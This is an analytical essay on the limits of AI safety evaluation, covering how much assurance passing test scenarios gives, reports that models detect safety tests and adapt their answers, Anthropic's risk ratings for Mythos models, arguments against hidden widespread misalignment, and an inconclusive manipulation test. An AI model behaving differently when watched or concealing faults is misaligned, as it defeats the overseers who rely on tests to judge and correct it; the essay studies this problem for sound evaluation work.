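Running more scenarios provides only limited assurance. A model that passes 1,000 scenarios without a failure could still fail in up to about 0.3% of similar situations, or 3,000 times in a million, at 95% confidence. That limit assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of real situations and that the model behaves the same way in both. If it behaves differently in tests, another 1,000 passes add very little.

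Developers therefore need evidence from outside staged tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use. Internal use is real work, so it is much more realistic than a staged test, but it includes few of the rare, high-stakes situations that matter most.

### How Anthropic words its conclusion

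Anthropic states its conclusion as an estimate of risk, not as a claim that its models are safe. In September 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Mythos 5.1 as "low rather than very low", and attributed the change to its "increased uncertainty" after the cybersecurity incidents. It kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed.

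This resembles how a GRADE panel lowers its rating for indirect evidence, but GRADE separates the size of an effect from the panel's certainty about it. Anthropic's "low" combines the two, so a reader cannot tell from the word alone whether Anthropic has good evidence that the risk is small or has weak evidence and has adjusted its estimate to allow for that.

One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Such misalignment means, roughly, serious and widespread faults in the models that nobody has found. Anthropic supports the claim with four narrower ones. The alignment assessment and experience with earlier models each make such faults "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of the actual training each make them only "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic therefore draws a weaker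 conclusion from the staged tests and its other evidence about behaviour than from all the evidence together.

Combining evidence in this way is reasonable if the pieces can fail independently. Suppose the chance of a hidden fault is initially 20%, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely without a fault as with one. Four independent pieces divide the odds of a fault by 3⁴, or 81, and reduce the chance to about 0.3%. If all four depend on the same assumption, and so amount to one piece, the chance is still about 8%. Experience with earlier models comes partly from similar tests, so the real evidence probably lies between these extremes. Anthropic itself lists this limitation: "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

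Outside reviewers have had limited ways to check the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who work only from a document can find mistakes in the reasoning, but they add no new observations of how the models behave.

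In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to separate strong models and had measured performance against "simulated rather than human targets". The use of simulated targets is a sound reason not to report that the model can manipulate people, but it applies equally to reassuring results from simulations.
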